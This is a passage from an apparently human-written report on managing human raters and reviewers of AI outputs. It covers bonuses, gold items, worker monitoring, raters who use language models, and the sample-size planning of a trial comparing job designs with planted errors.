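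However, the rule is harsh on careful raters. The rater in the first row has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten questions and losing the whole bonus. If she dislikes risk, she will skip questions she could probably answer correctly. Paying a secure hourly wage and applying the rule only to a modest bonus would reduce that problem.

Raters probably skip the difficult items, so the buyer can also send skipped items to a specialist, much as Xu and colleagues concentrated human effort on likely mistakes.

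### When higher pay improved quality

In a well-known 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people on Mechanical Turk different rates to sort images and solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Mason and Watts attribute the lack of improvement in quality to anchoring, where people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated.

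In a study using word puzzles, how people were paid mattered more than how much. Paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found. This suggests paying raters for each whole answer they check instead of for each separate score, though they could still rush through the answer.

Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues tested bonuses for good work in 2015, also on Mechanical Turk. Bonuses improved proofreading, where careful reading catches more mistakes, but didn't help with tasks where more effort made little difference to the result. The bonus had to be large enough for people to notice, but the exact standard for earning it mattered less. Ho and colleagues also found that people thought the buyer might reject poor work, so even a flat payment seemed to depend partly on quality.

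A bonus for accuracy can help when more effort would improve the rating. A rater who compares two medical answers can do better by looking up the dose, and the bonus gives her a reason to do it. It won't help much if she lacks the knowledge to understand what she finds, or if the two answers differ only in style. It may also add little on a platform where raters already fear losing their accounts over poor work.

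In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested pay and instructions together. They asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user. One group got clear rules, such as requiring ramps to have a handrail. Another got the vague standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help, and a third got incomplete rules. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen labels were correct.

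| Condition | Correct labels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Clear rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, and the bonus raised it by about 2. People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, so they were evidently trying harder. But looking longer at a ramp doesn't tell anyone whether it needs a handrail if the standard is vague. The bonus made a statistically reliable difference only under clear rules, where accuracy reached 86.7%.

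The bonus may also have had little effect because it depended on so few labels. Somebody who labelled 75% of the images correctly would pass the check about 53% of the time. Somebody at 85%, close to the average under clear rules, would pass about 82% of the time. Improving from 85% to 87% would raise their chance of passing by about 5 percentage points, adding only about 15 pence to their expected earnings from a £3 bonus. A larger sample or a graded bonus would have given these people more reason to improve.

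The clear rules were also far cheaper than the bonus. If about two thirds of people earned the bonus, as their average accuracy suggests, it cost around £2 per person and added about two correct labels. The rules added almost 11 correct labels and took less than 40 extra seconds. Laux and colleagues also conclude that rules are more cost-efficient, though they didn't count the cost of writing them.

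Some of the gain from clear rules arises because one of the researchers had used the same rules to set the correct labels. A person given the vague standard could reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would count that as a mistake. A buyer with a fixed definition still benefits from clear rules, because the labels match what the buyer wants. In preference work, a detailed rule can make raters agree by replacing their own preferences with the client's, which defeats the purpose if the client wants to learn what people prefer.

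### Whether payment crowds out motivation

All of this assumes that a reward adds to the motivation a person already has. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), also known as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, argues that a reward can reduce that motivation. It is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

Santy and colleagues argue that people on data platforms start out with some interest in the work and also want to be paid, but that over time the payment replaces the interest, which is known as crowding out. As people lose interest, buyers raise rewards and tighten control to keep up quality, and people respond by looking for the fastest way to earn the money, such as letting an AI system do the task. Santy and colleagues think that splitting work into tiny pieces makes this worse, because people lose sight of its purpose.

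Two theories could explain the loss of interest. According to self-perception theory, people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a rater paid for every label concludes that she does the work for the money. According to self-determination theory, people need to feel that they act by choice, and rewards can make an activity feel like an obligation.

The main experimental evidence Santy and colleagues describe is a 1973 study by Mark Lepper and colleagues of preschool children who liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward for drawing spent less free time on it afterward than children who got no reward or an unexpected one. The drawings they made for the reward were also rated slightly lower in quality.

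That result doesn't apply well to rating. The children already enjoyed drawing, and they lost interest after the rewards had stopped. A rater may never have wanted to compare answers for fun, and her pay continues for as long as she works. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia, where unpaid contributors produce excellent work, but those contributors choose subjects that interest them. Few people would probably volunteer to compare 500 answers about tax.

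Crowding out is more plausible for interesting work. Laux and colleagues cite several meta-analyses, which agree that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting tasks but disagree about interesting ones. A cardiologist who enjoys difficult cases may therefore have more motivation to lose than someone who labels entrances. For her, a secure hourly rate is probably safer than a bonus that draws her attention to money with every answer.

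The closest test with crowd workers is *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2021), a 2011 conference paper with a later online publication date. Rogstadius and colleagues varied both the pay and the stated purpose of a task on Mechanical Turk. Presenting the task as a way to help others improved the quality of the work. Pay and purpose also reinforced each other, the opposite of what crowding out predicts.

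The quality result conflicts with Chandler and Kapelner's larger experiment, in which explaining the purpose hardly improved accuracy. Still, neither experiment gives a reason to hide the purpose from paid raters, and Rogstadius and colleagues give a reason to combine pay with an explanation of the purpose.

Their result is evidence against the idea that payment immediately destroys motivation. It is weaker evidence against the gradual loss that Santy and colleagues describe, because that could take months of paid work to appear. To test for it, researchers would need to follow the same raters over a long contract, with some on secure pay and others on frequent bonuses.

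Santy and colleagues allow for small rewards that get people started, and they suggest collecting data through games that people play for pleasure. They acknowledge that few such games have lasted, and that games attract some groups of people more than others. They also suggest recognising people only after they have contributed, so that the prospect of money doesn't shape their behaviour. That may suit people playing a game, but raters who live on their earnings need to know what the work pays before they accept it.

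## Checking the work and monitoring the worker

Anyone who pays for careful work needs a way to tell whether it was careful. A manager can check a rater's judgments, for example with gold items, whose correct answers are already known, or monitor her while she works, using timers, activity trackers and screenshots. Checking judgments measures something close to what the buyer wants. Monitoring mostly records speed and movement, which a rater can produce without reading anything.

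### Checks on judgments

*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) credits Sorokin and Forsyth with first describing three basic methods in 2008: using gold items, having workers grade each other, and collecting several labels per item. Buyers can also use repeated items and expert audits. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Check | Detects | Misses | How a rater can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
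| Gold items | Mistakes where the answer is certain | Kinds of error that the gold items don't contain | Learn to recognise gold items |
| Repeated items | Random clicking | Any shortcut she uses every time | Follow one simple rule |
| Agreement | Judgments unlike the group's | Mistakes that most of the group makes | Guess what the others will choose |
| Expert audit | Subtle errors and the reasons for them | Errors outside the sample | Learn the expert's tastes |

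Agreement is the riskiest of these checks because it can punish the most careful people. Suppose one item in ten includes an answer with an invented reference. Only 30% of raters look the reference up, and the other 70% prefer that answer because it seems well sourced. On all other items, any two raters agree 95% of the time. A rater's average agreement with a colleague is then:

looks references up: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%

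doesn't look them up: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

A manager who dismisses the raters with the lowest agreement would dismiss the ones who check references, so agreement would rise while the labels got worse. A majority vote wouldn't help either, since five raters drawn from this group would choose the answer with the invented reference 84% of the time.

A rater can also be in the minority on an item with no single right answer. If 30% of people share her view, two randomly chosen colleagues will both disagree with her 49% of the time. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that most researchers use one to five raters per item. Its simulations, which used data on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, suggest that this is often too few to capture natural disagreement.

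It is safer to use disagreement to choose which items an expert reads. The expert should judge each item before seeing the rater's label, because people can defer to a judgment they have already seen, as the Greek teachers did with suggested grades.

### A test of visible gold items

Gold items are usually hidden, but with visible gold, the rater sees the right answer as soon as she submits her own. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested visible gold on a task where some items take much more work than others. People on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around every face in 140 photographs, each with 1 to 14 faces. Finding every error in a long answer is similar, because the rater doesn't know in advance how many there are.

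The researchers scored each face by how closely the worker's box overlapped the correct one, from 0 to 100, with 0 for a missed face. In the standard arrangement, accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. They then tried several common remedies:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average task time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.7 | 183 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 | 227 |
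| Low basic pay, plus a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 | 243 |
| Image split into small tasks, faces marked by other workers | 71.7 | 614 |
| Image split into small tasks, faces marked from the answer key | 67.5 | 558 |
| Each worker adds to or corrects the last one's boxes | 55.6 | 164 |
| Visible gold, one for every four ordinary images | 75.5 | 168 |

Only visible gold did better than the standard arrangement, and only by about two points. After each gold image, workers saw how many faces they had missed, how many boxes matched no face, and the correct boxes next to their own. The large drop under the bonus may be due to distrust, since workers had to do most of the work for a payment the buyer had only promised.

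An improved version reached 79.3, mainly because workers did better on the images with the most faces. It used gold images often at first and less often later, showed workers a running accuracy score, and paid a bonus for good scores. A worker who failed a gold image immediately got another one, and was blocked after three failures in a row with a low average.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from feedback, because workers in the basic visible-gold group were also warned that poor results could exclude them from future tasks. No group got feedback without consequences, or the same warning with hidden gold. Offering a bonus instead of the warning made no reliable difference. Many workers also left the visible-gold conditions after a few images, which Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome as a sign that quality checks deter some people. The averages may therefore have risen partly because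 of who stayed. The two-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because the significance tests counted each image separately although only 24 people produced the standard results.

The timing of the gold images matters for attention. When workers saw them only at the start, quality declined as they did more images. It stayed steady when gold images continued throughout, though the two groups had the same average accuracy. Continuing them doesn't have to add much work. Over 100 tasks, gold images make up 20% of the work if there is one for every four ordinary images, but 11% if they are frequent at first and then taper off.

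### Using a gold item as a test or as feedback

The same gold item can be used as a control or as feedback. For example, an item might pair two medical answers, one of which recommends a dangerous dose. If the item is a control, the result goes to the manager, and the rater may hear nothing until she loses access to the project. If it is feedback, she immediately sees the dangerous dose, the correct figure and its source. This gives her the knowledge of results that Hackman and Oldham's model requires. She can also object if the gold answer is wrong. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that raters can't do this when the gold is hidden.

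The two uses conflict, because an item can't fairly test a rater again once she has seen it explained. She may also tell her colleagues about it, and Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that browser plug-ins can help workers spot gold items in advance. A manager could keep two sets of gold items, one to explain to raters, with no effect on their pay, and one to keep hidden and use for decisions about pay or access. If 10 items in 100 are gold, each set might have five.

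Items with explanations can also teach raters the buyer's tastes. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research showing that the examples chosen for training can bias people's later answers. In preference work, it makes sense to explain only clear errors, such as a wrong dose or an instruction the AI didn't follow, and not why one good poem is better than another.

### Timers, activity trackers and screenshots

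Monitoring tools have a different set of weaknesses:

| Tool | Detects | Misses | How a rater can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Answers too fast for anyone to have read the item | Time spent on something else with the item open | Wait before submitting, or skim to meet a limit |
| Activity tracker | Long absences from the computer | Reading and thinking | Move the mouse, or avoid long texts |
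| Screenshots | Other windows on the screen | Attention, and anything on a second device | Use a phone |

Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes how an activity tracker changed his work for an AI training platform, which he does not name. The software treated mouse movement as work, and anyone whose activity score fell below 65% risked restricted access to tasks. He began moving the mouse while he read and between typed sentences. He also stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching video clips, because they would lower his score however well he did them. He did not object to the software recording his hours. This is one worker's account, but such a score would plausibly steer other people away from work that requires careful reading.

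Workers on Outlier have also described software that tracks their activity and takes screenshots. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* quotes them and a source who said that the aim is accurate payment, not continuous surveillance. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that regulators have not established any wrongdoing. The complaints concern whether the data collection is lawful, so their outcome won't show whether tracking improves the labels.

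Complaints about time limits go back at least to Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report in which workers said they sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge a response. One task included a user's question, Bard's answer, and several other sentences with their sources. The rater who told Bianet that her client had cut its time limits said the project's workforce tripled at the same time, which she thought forced people to compete for tasks. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among American data workers' problems. These accounts are good evidence that some raters feel rushed, but they don't show how many more mistakes the limits cause.

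A short time on an item doesn't reliably show carelessness. A cardiologist may see in ten seconds that a dose is dangerous, while a careless rater may spend the same ten seconds choosing the longer answer. A long time doesn't reliably show care either. In the face-labelling study, people paid a bonus per box took 243 seconds on average and scored 59.5, while those with the improved visible gold took 168 seconds and scored 79.3. Those times ran from accepting a task to submitting it, so they could include breaks.

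Gold items can help a manager interpret rating times. A fast rater who passes difficult gold items is probably skilled, and the manager has no reason to slow her down. If she fails them, she may be skimming. A slow rater who fails probably needs clearer instructions or more training, and a tighter time limit would make things worse.

### Effects on performance, stress and satisfaction

Research on other jobs gives little reason to expect monitoring to improve work. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that monitoring increases stress. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that people had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them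 more openly and less invasively.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached similar conclusions from 70 samples:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | People |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 3,258 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 8,194 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 9,497 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing online | 0.09 | 2,815 |

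Monitoring's correlations with stress and satisfaction are small, each explaining about 1% of the variation between people. Studies found no relationship between monitoring and performance, whether they measured quality or quantity. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies, so short experiments probably understate the strain of a monitored job.

The average correlation between monitoring and performance is close to zero, but Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between −0.21 and 0.19. Three newer studies by a different Liu and colleagues suggest a possible reason for this variation. Monitoring can make people feel treated as objects, and some respond with hostility and work worse, while others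 try to solve the problem and work better. One of the studies followed 96 people for ten days. Employees who had negotiated personal opportunities for development were more likely to respond constructively.

Visible gold gives raters feedback, which may add to their stress and lower their satisfaction. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not. Its correlation with satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without. Siegel and colleagues found these differences by comparing separate studies, so something other than the feedback may explain them. Still, a running score that can get a worker blocked is likely to be stressful, and Hettiachchi and colleagues did not report workers' stress or satisfaction. A manager who adds visible gold should ask raters how they find it, as well as check whether their accuracy improves.

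Checks on the quality of work may work better than monitoring does on average. *The Invisible Eye* found that call-centre employees did better on measures of call quality when they were assessed more often. The assessments dealt with the calls themselves, so they were more like an expert audit than a mouse tracker. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that more frequent assessment caused the improvement.

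All of this evidence is limited as a guide to AI rating. Siegel and colleagues note that field research has concentrated on call centres, and half of the studies they combined date from 2009 or earlier. In one laboratory study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. An activity tracker is probably worse for a rater who reads long answers than for someone whose job is steady typing, but these studies didn't test that.

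### The hidden costs of control

Controls can also backfire by showing people that their employer doesn't trust them. The best-known experiment is Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 units of money and decided how many to give to another player, the principal, who received double that amount. Before the agent decided, the principal could set a minimum, which was 10 units in one version. Falk and Kosfeld found that agents could give less when the principal set a minimum.

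A minimum makes selfish people give more but can make generous people give less. Suppose half of the agents would freely give nothing and the other half would give 30 units, for an average of 15. With a minimum of 10, the selfish half give 10. If the generous half feel distrusted and cut their gift to 15, the average falls to 12.5. If they cut it only to 25, the average rises to 17.5. In this example, the minimum raises the average as long as the generous half cut their gifts by less than 10 units.

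Replications suggest that the reaction is real but usually too small to make control backfire, so their disagreement with the original study is mostly about the size of the effect. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) also observed hidden costs, although they called their paper *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study*. *Hidden Costs of Control: Three Repetitions and an Extension*, an earlier version of Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), had three repetitions with 364 people and described the results as largely in conflict with the original. The 2012 paper, *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium levels of control four times with 476 people. It largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found that they were usually too small to undermine the incentive significantly.

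The principal in this game sets a minimum and doesn't watch anybody, so the game is a better model of a required number of items per hour than of monitoring by screenshot. It also can't show how people react after months of control. The replications give a manager little reason to avoid a check that catches real carelessness. An activity tracker is harder to justify, because it may offend careful raters, and careless ones can fool it by moving the mouse.

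### Raters who use a language model

A rater can also satisfy many of these checks by asking a language model to do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise medical abstracts had used one. They based the estimate on keystroke records and software that classified text as human or generated.

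The same researchers and several colleagues then studied prevention in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. About 30% of workers used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. But workers who were asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

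These estimates date from 2023 and concern writing summaries, so they are a poor guide to how many raters use a model today. Raters who choose between two answers only click, so they leave no generated text to classify. Disabling paste would not stop a rater who copies the answers into a model and then clicks on its choice. Disabling copying would be more useful, but she could still photograph the screen.

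Most checks on judgments would also miss her. A good model can pass gold items with clear answers, and it will probably repeat its choice when an item reappears. If several raters use the same model, they will agree more often, which a manager may take as a sign of quality. The buyer then pays human rates for labels it could have generated itself, and the reward model is trained on the language model's preferences as if they were people's.

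The most practical ways to deter raters from using a model are probably a clear rule, an explanation of why the buyer needs a person's own judgment, and enough paid time to form one. A rater with three minutes to check several sources has a strong reason to use a model even if the rule forbids it. Having her explain an occasional choice in a short conversation takes a supervisor's time, but a spoken explanation would be harder to fake than a written one. If the buyer is happy for a model to do the easy items, it can run the model itself and give raters the rest, as Xu and colleagues did, so that it at least knows which labels came from people.

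## Testing one job design against another

Planted errors can be used to test job designs as well as individual reviewers. A company could randomly assign reviewers to either a routine or an enriched job, then compare how many planted errors each group catches. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with people who rate or review AI outputs, but several studies are similar enough to help plan one.

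### The closest studies

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. As part of their normal job, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. From week 9, they could use a filter to choose conversations, share interesting ones with each other and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' criticisms.

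Seven of the eight tutors then rated their sense of mastery higher, though they still found the work repetitive and doubted that their reviews mattered. They used the new version for only about three weeks, at the busy end of a semester, with no comparison group. The researchers didn't count the errors that tutors caught, so the study can't show whether the changes improved reviewing.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups over a year as they wrote and corrected conversations with an AI system. One group worked in the researchers' own organisation, earned an hourly wage and could talk to the researchers directly. The other worked for an outside service, was paid per task and got all its instructions through an intermediary. The internal group produced better conversations, but fewer and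 less diverse ones. Because the groups differed in employer, pay and contact with the researchers all at once, the study can't show which of these made the difference.

Random assignment solves that problem, and it is possible in real paid work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers followed the recommendations less often and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. That experiment changed one feature of the job. Researchers can also randomly assign workers to whole job designs, but then they can't trace a difference in results to a single feature.

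### Choosing the outcome

At a hypothetical company, reviewers approve or correct short AI-written replies to customers. In the routine job, they work through a shared queue. In the enriched job, each reviewer looks after one product, learns from an expert which of her decisions were wrong, and can propose changes to the instructions.

The main outcome should be the share of inserted errors that a reviewer blocks or corrects. A general satisfaction survey is worth adding but can't replace this count. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, notes that most vigilance research relies on measures such as hit rate and response time, which he criticises for revealing a lapse only afterwards. He therefore combines heart rate, skin temperature and eye movements with personal information, such as how someone slept.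 Sensors might help warn a doctor during a shift, but a company comparing two job designs can wait for the results. It could still ask reviewers how they slept, since sleep was among his predictors of vigilance in healthcare.

The comparison also has to include false alarms. Suppose routine reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 4% of sound replies, while enriched reviewers catch 70% and wrongly flag 7%. Both groups have a d′ of about 2.0, so the enriched reviewers flag more replies but are no better at telling good ones from bad. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend signal detection theory for studying people who oversee AI systems, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses it for language models in the same role. To measure false alarms, the company needs some replies that an expert has confirmed are sound.

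A comparison of job designs also needs a fixed definition of an error. One tutor in the study by Faas and colleagues noticed having criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. If reviewers disagree about whether a reply is too informal, their response to a planted "error" of tone will reflect their taste rather than their vigilance.

The company should write down its main outcome and method of analysis before the trial starts, so that nobody can later choose whichever measure favours the new design. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment with AI reviewers, is a good example because it finalised its hypotheses and analysis code after a 66-trial pilot, before the main run.

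### Inserting errors

Good inserted errors look like the AI system's real mistakes. An expert can collect past mistakes and put similar ones into new replies, including some where the AI left out something important. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives, where the assessment missed something. Overall, they caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct assessments. If one group of reviewers is given more omissions than the other, that difference alone could make the group look worse.

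The software should randomly choose which errors to insert from a large collection, so that the result doesn't depend on 20 particular mistakes that reviewers may tell each other about. It must also hold back any inserted error that a reviewer approves, or customers will receive it.

The errors should stay rare. If 2% of replies are already faulty, adding 20 errors to 2,000 replies raises the share to about 3%. A full-time reviewer would get through that many replies in roughly a week. Adding 200 errors would make the test quicker, but it would raise the share to almost 11% and might make everyone more alert than they would be in the permanent job.

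### Assigning people and work

The company should recruit reviewers before it decides who gets which job. Otherwise the most ambitious people may apply for the enriched one. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, give the same advice for medical trials that assign whole groups, such as hospital wards. They also recommend assigning the smallest units possible, because more units give a more precise result.

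The smallest unit this company can assign to a job design is one reviewer. If reviewers in the enriched job tell colleagues in the routine job which mistakes to look for, the difference between the groups will shrink. Hemming and Taljaard note that this kind of contamination biases the result in a predictable direction, and that allowing for it often takes fewer extra people than assigning whole groups would. But if the enriched job includes team meetings about unclear cases, the company has to assign whole teams.

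Pay should be the same in both groups, preferably by the hour. If the enriched job also paid more, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the work from the effect of the money. Both groups should also have the same breaks, and their results should be visible to the same people. The workers in Almog's study used AI advice differently when an evaluator could see how they used it. A dashboard that shows managers only one group's results could change that group's behaviour too.

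Reviewers in both job designs must also get the same mix of replies. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers. Some tried to check everything, while others concentrated on borderline cases or on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A reviewer in the enriched job who can choose her replies might therefore catch more errors only because she chose easier ones. To prevent this, the company can let her choose the order but require her to finish the whole batch.

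Time per reply is harder to equalise, because reading more slowly may be part of how enrichment works. A third group could do the routine job at the enriched group's pace. If the third group caught as many errors as the enriched group, the company could allow more time without changing the job.

### How many reviewers

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of inserted errors caught. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one of this size. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula. With p₁ and p₂ as the two detection rates and p̄ as their average, the number of inserted errors for each design is:

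n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives about 356. A slightly simpler formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives 354.

Both formulas assume that every judgment is independent, which isn't true if each reviewer judges 20 errors. A careful reviewer will catch most of hers and a careless one will miss many. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how alike one person's results are. At 0.05, with an average detection rate of 60%, reviewers' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The number of errors then has to increase by a factor called the design effect:

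design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

356 × 1.95 = about 694 errors, or 35 reviewers per design

The table shows how this changes with other assumptions:

| Errors per reviewer | ICC | Inserted errors per design | Reviewers per design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 516 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 694 | 35 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1,032 | 52 |

Doubling the errors per reviewer from 20 to 40 reduces the number of people needed by only eight per design, because the extra errors mostly add information about the same people. The number needed also depends heavily on the ICC, which the company should estimate from its own past checks if it can. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, the protocol for a workplace trial, took its ICC of 0.037 from an earlier study of Italian public servants.

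Assigning whole teams would require more people. Suppose reviewers work in teams of five, and judgments by different members of the same team have a correlation of just 0.01. The design effect rises to 2.75, and the company needs 10 teams, or 50 reviewers, for each design. Hemming and Taljaard also advise a statistical correction for small samples when there are fewer than about 40 teams in total.

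If reviewers get different numbers of inserted errors, the required number of reviewers rises again. Hemming and Taljaard suggest using 25% more units as protection, which would mean 44 reviewers per design instead of 35. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes more exact adjustments for unequal groups and for people who leave.

A company can reduce the number of reviewers it needs by testing everyone on 20 inserted errors before it assigns the jobs, so that the analysis can allow for how good each reviewer was to begin with. If the differences between reviewers stay the same, about 26 people per job design would be enough. Having everyone do both jobs in turn would be even more efficient in theory, but a reviewer who has learned from expert feedback can't forget it when she returns to the routine job. Hemming and Taljaard warn against this study design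 when such carry-over is likely.

Many companies have fewer reviewers than this. With 10 reviewers per design and 20 errors each, an observed gain of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 23. A trial of that size can expose practical problems, but its result wouldn't prove that the design works or that it doesn't.

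Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter and treating published effects as upper bounds, because studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Smaller differences take more reviewers to detect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would require about 144 reviewers per design, four times as many as detecting a rise to 70%.

### Running the trial for long enough

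A one-week test would provide 20 inserted errors per reviewer, but it would mostly measure how people respond to something new. Herzberg's correspondents did worse at first and began to improve only in the third month. The combined clerical jobs looked good early but worse after two years. Laux and colleagues found that labellers became faster and more accurate even within a single session, so beginners in a more complicated job may need time to catch up.

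A six-month trial would be a reasonable compromise for work that will continue for years. The company could treat the first two months as a learning period, insert errors throughout the trial, and base its decision on the last four months. Publishing the results from the first two months separately would show whether the effect was growing or fading. On a three-month contract, the learning period accounts for a large part of the cost, so the company should include it in the comparison.

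Some reviewers will leave before the test ends. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which reviews long studies of crowd workers, cites retention rates from 80% after a week to 56% over a year. At 56%, the company would have to start with 63 people per design to finish with 35.

Departures can bias the comparison even if the company recruits extra people. If the most bored people leave the routine job, those who remain may be unusually attentive, and the routine design will look better than it is. The company should report how many people left each group and compare their scores from before the trial. It should also analyze everyone as part of the group they started in, even if they later moved to the other job.

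### Results by time on shift

The company should record when each inserted error appeared and how long the reviewer had been working since her last break. It can then compare the first, middle and last third of each person's shift. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) made this kind of comparison for judges who saw pairs of documents and chose the one they thought a person had written. The share of choices that went to one type of document was 45.9% in the first third, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% in the last, so there was no sign of fatigue.

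Following the same people avoids a weakness of Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which the early and late results came from different testers. Errors also have to appear at random times, since a reviewer would seem to get worse if the errors that are hard to spot came late.

A trial large enough to compare overall detection may still be too small to compare the declines. With 35 reviewers and 20 errors each, every third of the shift contains only about 233 errors per design. The difference between the two groups' declines would have a margin of error of about 12 points. If enrichment halved a 10-point decline, this trial would probably not detect the improvement.

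Speed is worth recording alongside accuracy. Knaeble and colleagues tested three ways of ordering images and found that accuracy was within one percentage point of 85% in all three groups. But people who saw images grouped together produced 14.4 correct labels a minute, compared with 12.5 for those who saw them in random order. The session lasted about an hour, and the researchers recommend repeating the test over several days.

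### What each further error costs

Suppose the trial finds that enriched reviewers catch 70% of errors and routine reviewers 60%. Routine review costs $20 an hour and covers 60 replies. Enriched review covers 50 and costs $24, because the company also pays for the experts who give feedback. With 2% of replies faulty, 1,000 replies contain 20 errors:

| | Routine | Enriched |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 16.7 | 20 |
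| Cost | $333 | $480 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 14 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 6 |

The enriched design costs $147 more and catches two more errors, or about $73 for each extra error. It is worth paying for if a missed error costs the company more than that, which is true of a wrongly promised refund of $200 but probably not of a misspelt name.

The cost of a missed error includes the work of correcting it. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models how AI affects the flow of work, points out that errors missed in review can create correction work later. If a wrong reply leads to two complaints and an hour of a supervisor's time, the company should count all of it. Averages can mislead, because one error in 100 may cost more than the other 99 together.

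*Counting the Bandages* applies similar reasoning to when checking is worthwhile. Checking a whole draft takes 27 minutes and an escaped error takes up 10 hours, so a full check saves time when more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The share of faulty replies matters just as much to the company. If 1% are faulty, enrichment catches one more error per 1,000 replies, at a cost of $147. If 5% are faulty, it catches five more, at $29 each. These figures assume constant detection rates, although people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

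False alarms can change the result of the comparison. If the false alarm rate rises from 4% to 7%, reviewers send back about 29 more sound replies per 1,000 reviewed. Sorting these out at $2 each adds $59 and raises the cost of catching each additional error to about $103.

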